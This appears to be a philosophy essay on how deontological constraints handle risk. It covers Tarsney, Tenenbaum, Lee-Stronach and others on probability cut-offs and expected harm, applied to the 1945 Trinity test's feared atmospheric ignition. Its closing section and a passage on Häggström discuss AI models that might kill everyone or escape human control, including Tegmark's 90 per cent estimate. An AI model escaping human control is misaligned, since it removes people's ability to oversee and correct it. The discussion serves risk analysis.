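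The reply is also less useful to a government than to the shooter. If each of its 100 steps endangered a different village, no villager would face more than a 0.01 per cent risk. But if every step could cause the same global disaster, all 100 steps would endanger everyone, and each person's risk would be about 1 per cent. Huemer notices that the individualist view still has an agglomeration problem when several acts endanger the same person. He allows that this may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer, but they are not rare in state policy. On the individualist view, the number of people who share a risk also makes no difference, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is treated just like a 1 per cent chance of killing one person.

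### Tarsney's argument from dominance

Tarsney tries to show that at least one cut-off isn't arbitrary. He uses a principle called stochastic dominance, which he illustrates with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The tails ticket pays less if the coin lands heads, but it is at least as likely as the heads ticket to pay any given amount or more, and it's more likely to pay $2. It therefore stochastically dominates the heads ticket, which there seems to be no good reason to prefer.

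Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did, keeping the promise is better than any pleasure and breaking it is worse than any loss, so Tarsney represents these values as plus and minus infinity. The probability that he promised is exactly one half. The table shows, for each value, the probability that each choice turns out at least that well.

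| Choice | −∞ | +5 | +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Going to the game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as good in every column and better in two, so he should paint. If the probability of a promise falls to 0.49, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance. This cut-off follows from the comparison, so nobody has to choose it.

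The probability of a promise needed for painting to dominate can be lower when the man is unsure what he would enjoy. If there is a one in three chance that his team will lose, and watching it lose would be worth −10, a probability of at least 0.4 is enough. The argument doesn't need infinite values either. Tarsney gets the same result with plus and minus 9,001, so a threshold deontologist can use the argument too. But it assumes that infringing the constraint is the worst thing that could happen. For a threshold deontologist, that is false when enough lives are at stake to override the constraint, so the argument works for her only below the threshold *T*.

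The same reasoning gives a cut-off of one half for the skier, which seems far too high. Dominance would not rule out shooting a man who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney admits that the argument applies the same cut-off to white lies and killing, and that nobody wants a judge to disregard a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent. He presents one half as a minimum, to which deontologists may add stricter rules. He also reports that the cut-off can fall close to zero, and vary with the gravity of the wrong, if the agent is uncertain enough about the value of all her options. That would be a better result, but it would make the shooter's duty to the skier depend partly on uncertainties that have nothing to do with the skier. Dominance gives a strong reason not to shoot someone who is probably innocent, but it does not support a cut-off of 5 per cent.

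Tarsney deals with agglomeration through a view he calls Minimalism. On this view, a deontologist assesses each choice by its possible results, but assesses a combination of choices only by whether each choice in it is permissible. The combined risk of the two shots therefore has no moral significance of its own, and if the shooter may kill each skier, he may kill both. Tarsney defends this by pointing out that deontologists already refuse to trade one choice against another. They say a person may not lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

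Smith and Jackson test this with a variation in which an expert marksman could kill both skiers with a single bullet. This looks like one act with a 7.8 per cent risk of killing an innocent person. Tarsney replies that the marksman is still making two choices, because he could have spared either man. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he is making one choice, and the risk is too high. So he may kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately, even though the bullet, the risk and the twenty people he would save are the same in both cases. Tarsney accepts that this is extremely counterintuitive.

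This result would be worse than counterintuitive in government. A parliament that had to approve or reject a ten-year programme in a single vote might have to reject it. If it split the programme into 100 stages and voted on each separately, it could approve them all without doing anything wrong. The extra votes would not make the people in danger any safer unless somebody used one to stop the programme.

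Tarsney thinks absolutists have to accept something like this, because the alternatives are no better. Suppose that a woman may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then she may presumably do so 1,000 times in her life, or press 1,000 such buttons at once, or press a master button that has the same effect as pressing them all. In each case she is 99.996 per cent certain to kill somebody, and on average she will kill ten people and save 10,000. It would be odd to object only if the risks were linked so that exactly ten people were sure to die, or only if she learned their names. But then she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. He thinks the least implausible point for an absolutist to start objecting is when the master button is the only button she has.

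This argument does little to undermine threshold deontology. If *T* is 500 lives for each person killed, a threshold deontologist can accept the conclusion, because the woman saves 1,000 people for each one she kills. If *T* is 5,000, the threshold deontologist can reject the starting point, because taking a 1 per cent risk of killing one person to save ten also saves 1,000 lives per expected death. The argument works only against a threshold deontologist who gives a 1 per cent risk less weight than its size warrants.

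### Rules about acts instead of outcomes

Tenenbaum thinks that participants in the debate go wrong when they multiply probabilities by values. Multiplying makes sense for a consequentialist, who wants to bring about as much good as possible. A deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful isn't trying to produce as much respect as possible, and she has no reason to think that a 10 per cent chance of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

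Tenenbaum proposes that deontological rules govern kinds of act, and that a change in risk can change what kind of act someone is performing. Killing a person, endangering a person and exposing a person to a trivial risk are three kinds of act, each with its own rule. For example, one may endanger somebody's life only for the sake of a very significant good, so a driver may chase a murderer at high speed but may not do the same to get an apology from a motorist who cut him off. The kind of act doesn't depend only on the probability of death. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting would count as endangering him.

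The skier case then depends on what the shooter knows. If he knows the skier is a culpable attacker, he may kill the skier. If he doesn't know this, the ordinary rule against killing applies and the ten people die. With two skiers, he asks the same question about each. This test doesn't use percentages, so they can't add up past a limit.

Tenenbaum also has an explanation of why graver harms require more evidence. The owner of a llama may know that it doesn't spit, and may let a child pet it for $20. If he then hears that llama saliva would leave the child in agony for life, it's no longer clear that he knows it doesn't spit. This is plausible, but it makes the verdict depend on the word "know", which people apply differently. Two officers could agree that a skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent and disagree about whether they know that he is guilty. They could both apply a numerical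 cut-off, although it would be arbitrary.

Repeated risks also raise a problem here. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is an enemy combatant, and also know that over a long war he will probably kill a civilian by mistake. Tenenbaum responds by accepting that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act is permissible. He describes someone who brings a dog to the office, where a colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog. On any one day the risk is trivial. Then he takes a job as the lift operator and keeps the dog with him all day. He could call it a tragic coincidence if his colleague fell ill after one unlucky ride, but not if she fell ill after he had spent years riding up and down with the dog.

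Tenenbaum finds the same pattern in prudence. A careful cyclist can reasonably ride to one concert in heavy traffic and still decide not to cycle to work every day for ten years, because an accident would then be quite likely. She may even make an occasional exception. Tenenbaum treats the daily commute as a separate action that the cyclist has to judge as a whole.

This reply is the most helpful one for thinking about a government's 100 steps, and it doesn't depend on absolutism. The programme is itself something the government does, so officials who know about it can't insist on considering only the next step. Tenenbaum adds that when one act in a series would be pointless without the rest, the wrongness of the series "trickles down" to each act. Most stages of a long research programme are like this. The first tenth of a reactor, for example, is useless without the rest.

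Tenenbaum thinks that going to war and running a criminal justice system are essentially different from the individual killings and trials they involve, so different rules may apply to them. But he doesn't provide a test for deciding which programmes qualify, and any government would like to say that its own does. A rule against endangering people is of limited use if a large enough programme is exempt from it.

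### Ranking duties above benefits

Other philosophers have tried to build the priority of constraints into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that some versions of absolutism cannot succeed. Suppose a theory forbids an act whenever the act's own risk exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the alternatives. If the theory permits some risks and forbids others, and always gives a verdict, its verdict on the same conduct must sometimes depend on whether that conduct is described as one act or several. This generalises the agglomeration problem to any fixed limit, including one on expected harm. Such a theory also cannot guide someone whose every option exceeds the limit, because it forbids them all, including the least wrongful.

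He finds two kinds of rule that avoid these results. One ranks acts by how well they respect constraints and uses benefits only to break ties. It never leaves an agent without a permissible option, but it is extremely strict. Martin Smith (2025), who is not the Smith who wrote with Jackson, describes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. The drive has a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. Under this rule the driver has to stay at home, however many friends have headaches.

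Lee-Stronach's other rule limits how much benefits can count when they compete with a constraint. In Barrington's example, killing an innocent person has a value of −10 million and benefits can never total more than 1,000, so no benefit can justify a risk of killing greater than one in 10,000. This cut-off follows from the values and is not a separate rule.

The limit also makes the verdict on the two skiers consistent. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −100, and saving lives can never count for more than 5. Let saving ten people be worth 4.5 and saving twenty be worth 4.8. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, shooting one has an expected value of 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. Shooting the other as well would add only 0.3 in benefits and another 4 in expected wrongdoing. So the shooter may kill either skier but not both, and there is no contradiction, because each shot is right only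 if he doesn't take the other. But it is hard to explain to the second group of ten that they will die because he has already saved the first group.

Lee-Stronach justifies the limit by arguing that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. Making a society happy by torturing a child, for example, has little or no moral value. This might explain why benefits count for less when someone obtains them through a wrong, but it doesn't explain why saving the second group should count for so little when the first shot very probably killed a murderer. Barrington similarly objects that if the value of saving lives approaches a maximum, a person whose day's work will already save five million people could be required to keep a dollar instead of saving one more.

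Under another group of models, the agent should ignore very improbable outcomes. This would allow the drive to the pharmacy, but it also allows someone to divide a large risk into small ones within a single act. Barrington compares two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. Outcomes with a probability below 0.3 per cent are ignored. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's would hit one of two equally likely buildings, one with 99 civilians and the other with 101. Boris may not fire, because 0.4 per cent is above the cut-off, but Doris may, because each of her two possible outcomes has a probability of 0.2 per cent and is therefore ignored.

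A government could do the same with a catastrophe by listing every way and every month in which it might happen. In Martin Smith's example, ten of the ten million pills in a pile are poisoned, and the cut-off for ignoring an outcome is one in five million. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, the chance of picking any particular one is below the cut-off, so an agent who ignored every such outcome would have nothing left to consider. In an earlier model, Lee-Stronach avoided this problem by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely one. Smith replies that the verdict still depends on how finely one divides the outcomes.

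Smith's own solution is to measure risk by how much explanation an outcome would need. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, something unusual must have happened. If someone takes a pill at random from a pile with poison in it and dies, the death needs no special explanation. This is equally true of each poisoned pill, so dividing the outcomes doesn't make the danger disappear. On this measure, it would matter why the shooter thinks the skier is guilty. If 96 of every 100 skiers on the slope that day were assassins, this one's innocence would need no special explanation, and the shooter couldn't ignore the possibility. If the skier had announced his plan over the radio, his innocence would need an explanation.

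That distinction is attractive, but Smith concedes that his measure can class a highly probable outcome as negligible, and he leaves the problem for later work. The measure would also be hard to apply to a new technology, because people have no experience of what normally happens with it.

Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, still counts small probabilities. The agent rejects any option with too much expected wrongdoing, then chooses the best of the rest. If killing one person is valued at −10 million and the limit is −1,000, she may run a risk of up to one in 10,000 of killing one person, or one in 20,000 of killing two. Unlike with a simple cut-off, the permitted risk depends on how many people would die. But 100 steps that each had a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person would all pass, while the programme as a whole would be 100 times over the limit. So the agent still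 has to decide whether to apply the limit to each step or to the whole programme.

The filter has the opposite fault when the possible harm is global. With these values, an act that might kill all eight billion people alive would pass only if the chance of its doing so were at most one in 80 trillion. No government could be that confident about any major decision, including a decision to do nothing. Barrington acknowledges that the theory still needs a rule for cases where the filter removes every option.

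### Giving the constraint a finite weight

Huemer argues that the best way out is to give up absolutism for moderate deontology, also called threshold deontology. If a constraint has a finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of infringing it has a weight of *p* × *W*. An absolutist can't use this formula, because any fraction of an infinite weight is still infinite.

In the terms used for thresholds, the shot is permissible only if:

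*H ≥ p × T.*

Here *H* is the ten deaths at stake, and *T* is the number of lives that would justify killing someone who is certainly innocent. If *T* is 100 and the skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the shooter may fire because he needs to save at least four people and would save ten. If *T* is 1,000, he may not fire because he would need to save at least 40. There is still a highest acceptable probability that the skier is innocent, *H*/*T*, but it rises when more lives are at stake and falls when the wrong is more serious.

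The agglomeration problem disappears if *T* grows in proportion to the number of people killed. With *T* at 100, two shots that each have a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent skier must save eight lives to be justified, and they would save twenty. The 100 steps together carry 100 times the expected wrongdoing of one step, and the benefits have to be large enough to justify all of it. Holding more votes or listing outcomes separately does not reduce the total. When the benefits come only at the end, officials have to assess the whole plan from the start, because the first step alone carries risk and brings no benefit.

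Tarsney says Seth Lazar has developed an approach of this general kind, and objects that it gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. This is the old worry that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism. But a threshold deontologist can still hold that killing is wrong for reasons unrelated to its results, and use the numbers only to measure how strong those reasons are.

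Tenenbaum raises a more difficult objection, which is that the formula treats 25 shots at people who are each 4 per cent likely to be innocent as equivalent to one deliberate killing of a person whom the shooter knows to be innocent. The expected number of innocent deaths is one in both cases, but the second looks like a different and worse kind of act. Participants in Ryazanov and colleagues' studies judged uncertain killings largely in line with the formula, so it fits ordinary moral thinking to that extent, though ordinary thinking may be wrong. A threshold deontologist could meet the objection by giving extra weight to killing someone known to be innocent. This would change little for state programmes, since officials hardly ever know in advance who their victims will be.

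A threshold deontologist doesn't have to use the formula. She could keep her finite threshold and add that a constraint doesn't apply below a probability of, say, one in 1,000. But she would face the problems of the two skiers and of Boris and Doris just as an absolutist does, because those problems come from the cut-off and not from infinite weights. She would also need a separate view on whether such a small chance of catastrophe can override a constraint or end a permission, a question the first atomic test made urgent.

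A cut-off would weaken her view most where the possible harm is largest. Barrington imagines a man choosing between two cars with the same very small chance of crashing. A crash in the first would kill one person, but a crash in the second would kill billions because its battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons. If the chance of a crash is below the cut-off, he ignores it in both cases and has no reason to prefer the first car. Under the formula, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people counts as 8,000 killings.

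## The 1945 Trinity test and a small chance of ending all life

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. The sun gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. If a bomb started fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and the reaction spread, one explosion might kill everything on Earth. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity.

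By the time of the Trinity test, the project's physicists were convinced that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. If they were wrong, the test could kill everyone on Earth, and hardly anyone outside the project knew of the risk. About 140 million of the world's 2.3 billion people lived in the United States, so some 94 per cent of those at risk lived in other countries.

### What the physicists calculated

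Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, began working on Teller's question immediately. In Horgan's interview, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Meanwhile, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of Los Alamos, took a train to warn his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Bethe said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his answer, and that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations at Los Alamos.

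Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report known as LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, mostly in fast-moving fragments. The fragments heat the nuclei around them, which could then fuse too, but they also heat electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes. Let *G* be the rate at which fusion produces energy and *L* the rate at which radiation removes it. The burning can spread only if:

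*G > L.*

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists used a deliberately high estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Even so, *L* was greater than *G* at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They also found that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air. Even with a bomb that large, the electrons would lose further energy through Compton scattering.

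The report nevertheless ended by calling for more work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, presents this as a doubt that the project's leaders knew about when they went ahead. But the report, LA-602, dates from 1946, a year after Trinity, so it isn't evidence of what they had read before the test.

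Wiescher and Langanke say that Compton and Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 that experiments would be necessary to rule out a runaway reaction. The experiments had still not been done in 1945, and Wiescher and Langanke argue that without them nobody could call ignition impossible. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements, which showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

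### Did anyone set a limit of three in a million?

The novelist Pearl Buck made the story public in a 1959 magazine article based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the relevant passage. According to Buck, Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some later accounts, including Horgan's, change three in a million to one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

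When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's. The science writer Philip Ball writes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. LA-602 compares rates of energy and doesn't contain a probability of ignition. Buck's figure is therefore more useful as a hypothetical than as historical evidence.

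It also fits badly with Compton's other statements. He wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, this forbids any chance at all. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), an opinion piece citing a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, says Compton demanded a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. Perhaps Compton thought three in a million met that standard, but he would then have been taking the kind of chance he had called worse than accepting Nazi slavery.

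Bethe was more cautious just after the war than he was in 1976. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but acknowledged that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was mistaken. Ignition was in fact impossible, and the physicists had good reasons to think so, but it doesn't follow that they were entitled to assign it a probability of exactly zero.

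### The emergency after Germany's surrender

Compton's remark about slavery compares two disasters that both seemed possible in 1942. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers an atomic bomb. According to Ball, Compton and Oppenheimer thought the worry about a German bomb left them no option but to press ahead. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by that year, but the Americans didn't know this. If a well-founded fear of a Nazi victory could justify bombing cities, as Walzer believes, it might also have justified running a very small risk of igniting the atmosphere.

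Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, more than two months before Trinity. If an emergency justifies an act only while the danger lasts, as Walzer holds, the fear of a German bomb could justify research in 1943 but not a test explosion in July 1945.

The war with Japan was still killing many people, and officials hoped the bomb would end it. That was a serious reason to go ahead, but it wasn't a supreme emergency, since Japan was close to defeat and no longer threatened the survival of the United States. In 1943, a year of measurements on nitrogen fusion might have let Hitler get the bomb first, but in July 1945 it would have meant another year without the bomb in a war the United States was already winning.

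Germany's surrender also affected how much risk the United States was adding. Ord (2022) observes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that if Teller had been right, a secret German programme could have ignited the atmosphere just as easily as the American one. While both countries were thought to be racing, an American decision to stop would not have removed the danger. Once Germany was out of the war, nobody else was about to explode a bomb, so almost all of the risk in 1945 came from Trinity.

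If Bethe was entitled to be certain that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, the Trinity test needed no justification on that score. If some doubt remained, it did need one, and the strongest had disappeared when Germany surrendered two months earlier. How that doubt should have affected the decision to test depends on how a threshold deontologist should treat a harm that will probably never happen. She could multiply the harm by its probability, ignore it if it is unlikely enough, or consider only what actually happens.

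### Multiplying the harm by its probability

On Buck's figure, the expected harm of Trinity was:

*0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 deaths.*

About 420 of those expected deaths were American and 6,480 were foreign. On this approach, a threshold deontologist treats Trinity as she would treat a test that was sure to kill about 6,900 people. If she thinks each killing must save 50 lives to be justified, Trinity had to save 345,000 people.

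The best argument for multiplying the chance of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill starts from the position of each person at risk. Imagine a different weapons test that gives each of the world's 2.3 billion people an independent three-in-a-million chance of dying, for example from fallout. About 6,900 of them will almost certainly die, and few people would let a government do this merely to gain a military advantage. A farmer in India has the same chance of being killed by this fallout as by Trinity igniting the atmosphere, so if he can object to the fallout, he can object just as strongly to Trinity. Trinity is if anything worse, because if the atmosphere burns, his children and his village die too, and no later generations are born.

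A critic can answer that nearly 7,000 people actually die in the fallout case, whereas Trinity had a 99.9997 per cent chance of killing nobody. On this view, thresholds are for catastrophes, and an average over outcomes that mostly don't happen isn't a catastrophe. The cases do differ in this way, but it's unclear why the difference should count in Trinity's favour. One can reasonably prefer a near-certainty of 7,000 deaths to a tiny chance of extinction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (*Probing the Improbable*, 2008) argue that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths, whether one goes by expected value or is averse to risk. They would treat Trinity's 6,900 expected deaths as a minimum.

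A more serious problem is that multiplying harm by probability lets a large enough harm dominate any decision, however improbable it is. This resembles Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Häggström calculates that an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive kills 8,000 on average. He gives this serious weight but wouldn't forbid the model on that ground alone. If one also counts future people, and uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ of them could live on Earth, the average rises to 10 billion. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which would rule out even everyday acts such as crossing a street.

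Counting only people who are alive avoids the worst of this problem. The expected harm then cannot exceed the world's population times the probability of extinction, which is practically zero when that probability is 10⁻³⁰. The restriction is hard to defend in principle, since the loss of all later generations is surely part of what makes extinction terrible. But the 6,900 expected deaths on Buck's figure are enough to show that Trinity needed a strong justification, without any estimate of how many people might live in the distant future.

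### Ignoring harms that are too unlikely

The second approach uses a probability cut-off. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a three-in-a-million chance of ignition doesn't count against Trinity at all. In the case of the skier, the cut-off applied to the chance that an act is wrong. Here it applies to the chance of harm, but it faces the same objections about arbitrariness and dividing risks into small parts.

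Discussions of that case also include the argument for a cut-off, which is that people who tried to avoid every small chance of disaster could never act. Häggström points out that wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War, so even crossing a street has some probability of setting off a global catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues deal with this without a cut-off. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will somehow destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to, and the two possibilities cancel out. Trinity was different because Teller had described how exploding the bomb might start fusion in the air, which leaving it on its tower could not do. The pencil example is therefore no reason to ignore the risk of ignition.

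A true cut-off also has to be the same for every size of harm. Three in a million would be extraordinarily strict for a factory accident that might kill one worker. Presumably Compton, if he ever set the limit, chose it because everyone's life was at stake. But a limit that gets stricter as the possible harm grows is close to a limit on expected harm. Ord and colleagues show this with a particle accelerator, supposing for illustration that 1,000 expected deaths would be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, the highest acceptable probability of disaster would then be about 1.5 in ten million. Buck's limit likewise amounts to accepting 6,900 expected deaths.

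People who pick a limit without doing this calculation choose very different ones. Häggström reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. His limit is more than 6,000 times the one in Buck's article.

Repeated risks also add up differently here than they did with the two skiers. The doubt at Trinity was about the laws of physics. If nitrogen couldn't burn in that test, it couldn't burn in a second test of the same size either, so nearly all the danger was in the first. If every nuclear test had instead had an independent three-in-a-million chance of igniting the air, 1,000 tests would have had a combined chance of about 0.3 per cent. Each new kind of test did raise new doubts. Wiescher and Langanke say that the concern persisted through the testing programme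 as bombs grew more powerful and as scientists exploded them under water. A government that assigns every test the same risk will overestimate the risk of repeating a safe test and may underestimate the risk of a much larger one.

### Judging by what actually happens

A third view is that risks don't matter in themselves. Killing is wrong because people die, and Trinity killed nobody by igniting the atmosphere, which it could not have done. On this view, the 2.3 billion people supposedly at risk were never in danger and have no grounds for complaint.

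This view is right that the duties of remorse and compensation that remain after someone infringes a constraint depend a great deal on what happened. A driver who races through a village and kills a child owes the child's parents far more than an equally reckless driver owes the parents of a child he narrowly missed. The view also doesn't require putting a probability on an event that physics either allows or forbids.

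Judging the test by its actual outcome can't help anyone decide whether to run it. In July 1945 the people in charge needed to know whether it was permissible to go ahead, but they could only be completely sure of the outcome by exploding the bomb. It is also implausible that luck makes a reckless act permissible. A man who aims a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has done something seriously wrong even if the gun doesn't fire.

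If a gamble with everyone's life fails, nobody is left to condemn it, so people who judge such gambles by their results will only ever see successes, however reckless the gambles were. The actual outcome is a reasonable guide to what a government owes its victims afterwards, but expected harm is a better guide to whether it may take the risk.

### Discounting benefits in the same way

A government has to treat unlikely benefits the same way it treats unlikely harms. If officials ignore the chance of igniting the atmosphere because it is below one in 100,000, they can't justify Trinity by pointing to a one-in-a-million chance that Nazi holdouts had a bomb hidden in the Alps. If they weigh harms by their probability, they must also multiply the horror of a Nazi victory by the probability that the bomb would prevent one, which was practically zero after May 1945. If they look only at what happened,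 Trinity didn't ignite the atmosphere, but it also didn't save anybody from a German bomb, because there was none.

The war with Japan gave them a better case. Suppose an invasion would have killed 500,000 people, and the bomb had a one in ten chance of preventing it. The expected benefit is 50,000 lives, or about seven for each expected death on Buck's figure. A consequentialist who ignored future generations would approve, but a threshold deontologist who required 50 lives saved for each person killed would not. If probabilities below one in 100,000 are ignored, the benefit counts in full or nearly so, and the harm doesn't count at all. This rule is consistent, because it applies the same cut-off to benefits and harms, but it systematically favours people who want to risk a tiny chance of enormous harm for a moderately likely gain.

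Doing harm and preventing it are not symmetrical, as a deontologist might point out. The asymmetry makes the deaths she causes count for more than those she fails to prevent, but it doesn't give her a reason to discount the probability of causing them more heavily. If anything, she should be more reluctant to dismiss a small chance of killing people than a small chance of saving them.

People don't always follow this rule, as Ryazanov and colleagues found when they made the rescue uncertain instead of the harm. An official could easily break it too, because the disaster she hopes to prevent is vivid to her as the reason for her policy, while the disaster her policy might cause looks like a technicality. If she dismisses the second disaster because it will probably never happen, she should also ask how likely the enemy threat is.

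### When the calculation may be wrong

All of this assumes that the officials have a probability to work with. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue that a scientific report never quite provides one. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, it means that the chance is one in a billion *provided the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe, A the argument's being sound and ¬A its being flawed. Then:

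*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).*

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe follows is then one in a million, so the real risk is about 1,000 times what the report stated. If the catastrophe happened, it would almost certainly be because the argument was flawed.

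Suppose the physicists' argument implied that ignition was impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero. If there was a 1 per cent chance that the argument had a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of ignition given a flaw, the total risk was one in 100,000. That is 23,000 expected deaths, more than three times as many as Buck's figure implies. These numbers are invented, but they show that a risk can be worth worrying about even when a calculation rules it out.

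One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw, and may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite studies showing that hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong. One analysis put the risk that an American particle collider would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent. Five years after the collider started running, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a gap in the safety argument. It had relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but nobody could have observed anything else. After they corrected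 for this, the estimated risk was still tiny.

Ord describes a mistake the bomb designers made in the 1954 Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. It produced more energy than the form they were counting on. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 per cent, but after Castle Bravo he isn't sure that it was.

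The comparison is only partly fair, because the Castle Bravo team wanted an accurate prediction, whereas LA-602 exaggerated the danger on purpose, and an argument with a large margin can survive quite big mistakes. But exaggerating the reactions considered doesn't help with a reaction that was left out, which is what went wrong in 1954. CounterPunch, again citing Ord's book, says that the physicist Enrico Fermi worried about undiscovered phenomena of this kind.

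When a risk estimate is close to zero, allowing for unknown errors nearly always raises it, because it has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, such errors could just as well make the risk smaller. Allowing for error nearly always lowers an estimate close to 100 per cent, so an official who is 99 per cent sure that a weapon will end a war should lower that figure for the same reason that she raises her estimate of the danger.

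*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of physicists who quote minute probabilities, and reports that one of them spoke of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper is right that we can learn little about the real risk from such a number, but we also learn little from the fact that arguments can fail. The size of the correction depends on P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is.

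Independent arguments can reduce the uncertainty, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Bethe offered one in 1946. He estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and those elements don't explode there. He treated this as supplementary evidence, since the temperatures inside stars also came from theory. Still, an unknown reaction would have had to go unnoticed both in the laboratory and in the stars, which makes ignition much less plausible.

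Ord mainly criticizes how the project checked its work. Wartime secrecy ruled out any external review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a "red team" could have looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed, and that a separate group could have tackled the problem from scratch. Neither would have required telling the enemy anything. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a few of its scientists, was entitled to decide for everyone else that the checking had been thorough enough.

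### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and campaigns for AI safety, asked AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control before they release one, as he believed Compton had calculated the risk of the Trinity test. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three students had proposed calling this probability the "Compton constant". He said it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". His own calculation gave 90 per cent. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

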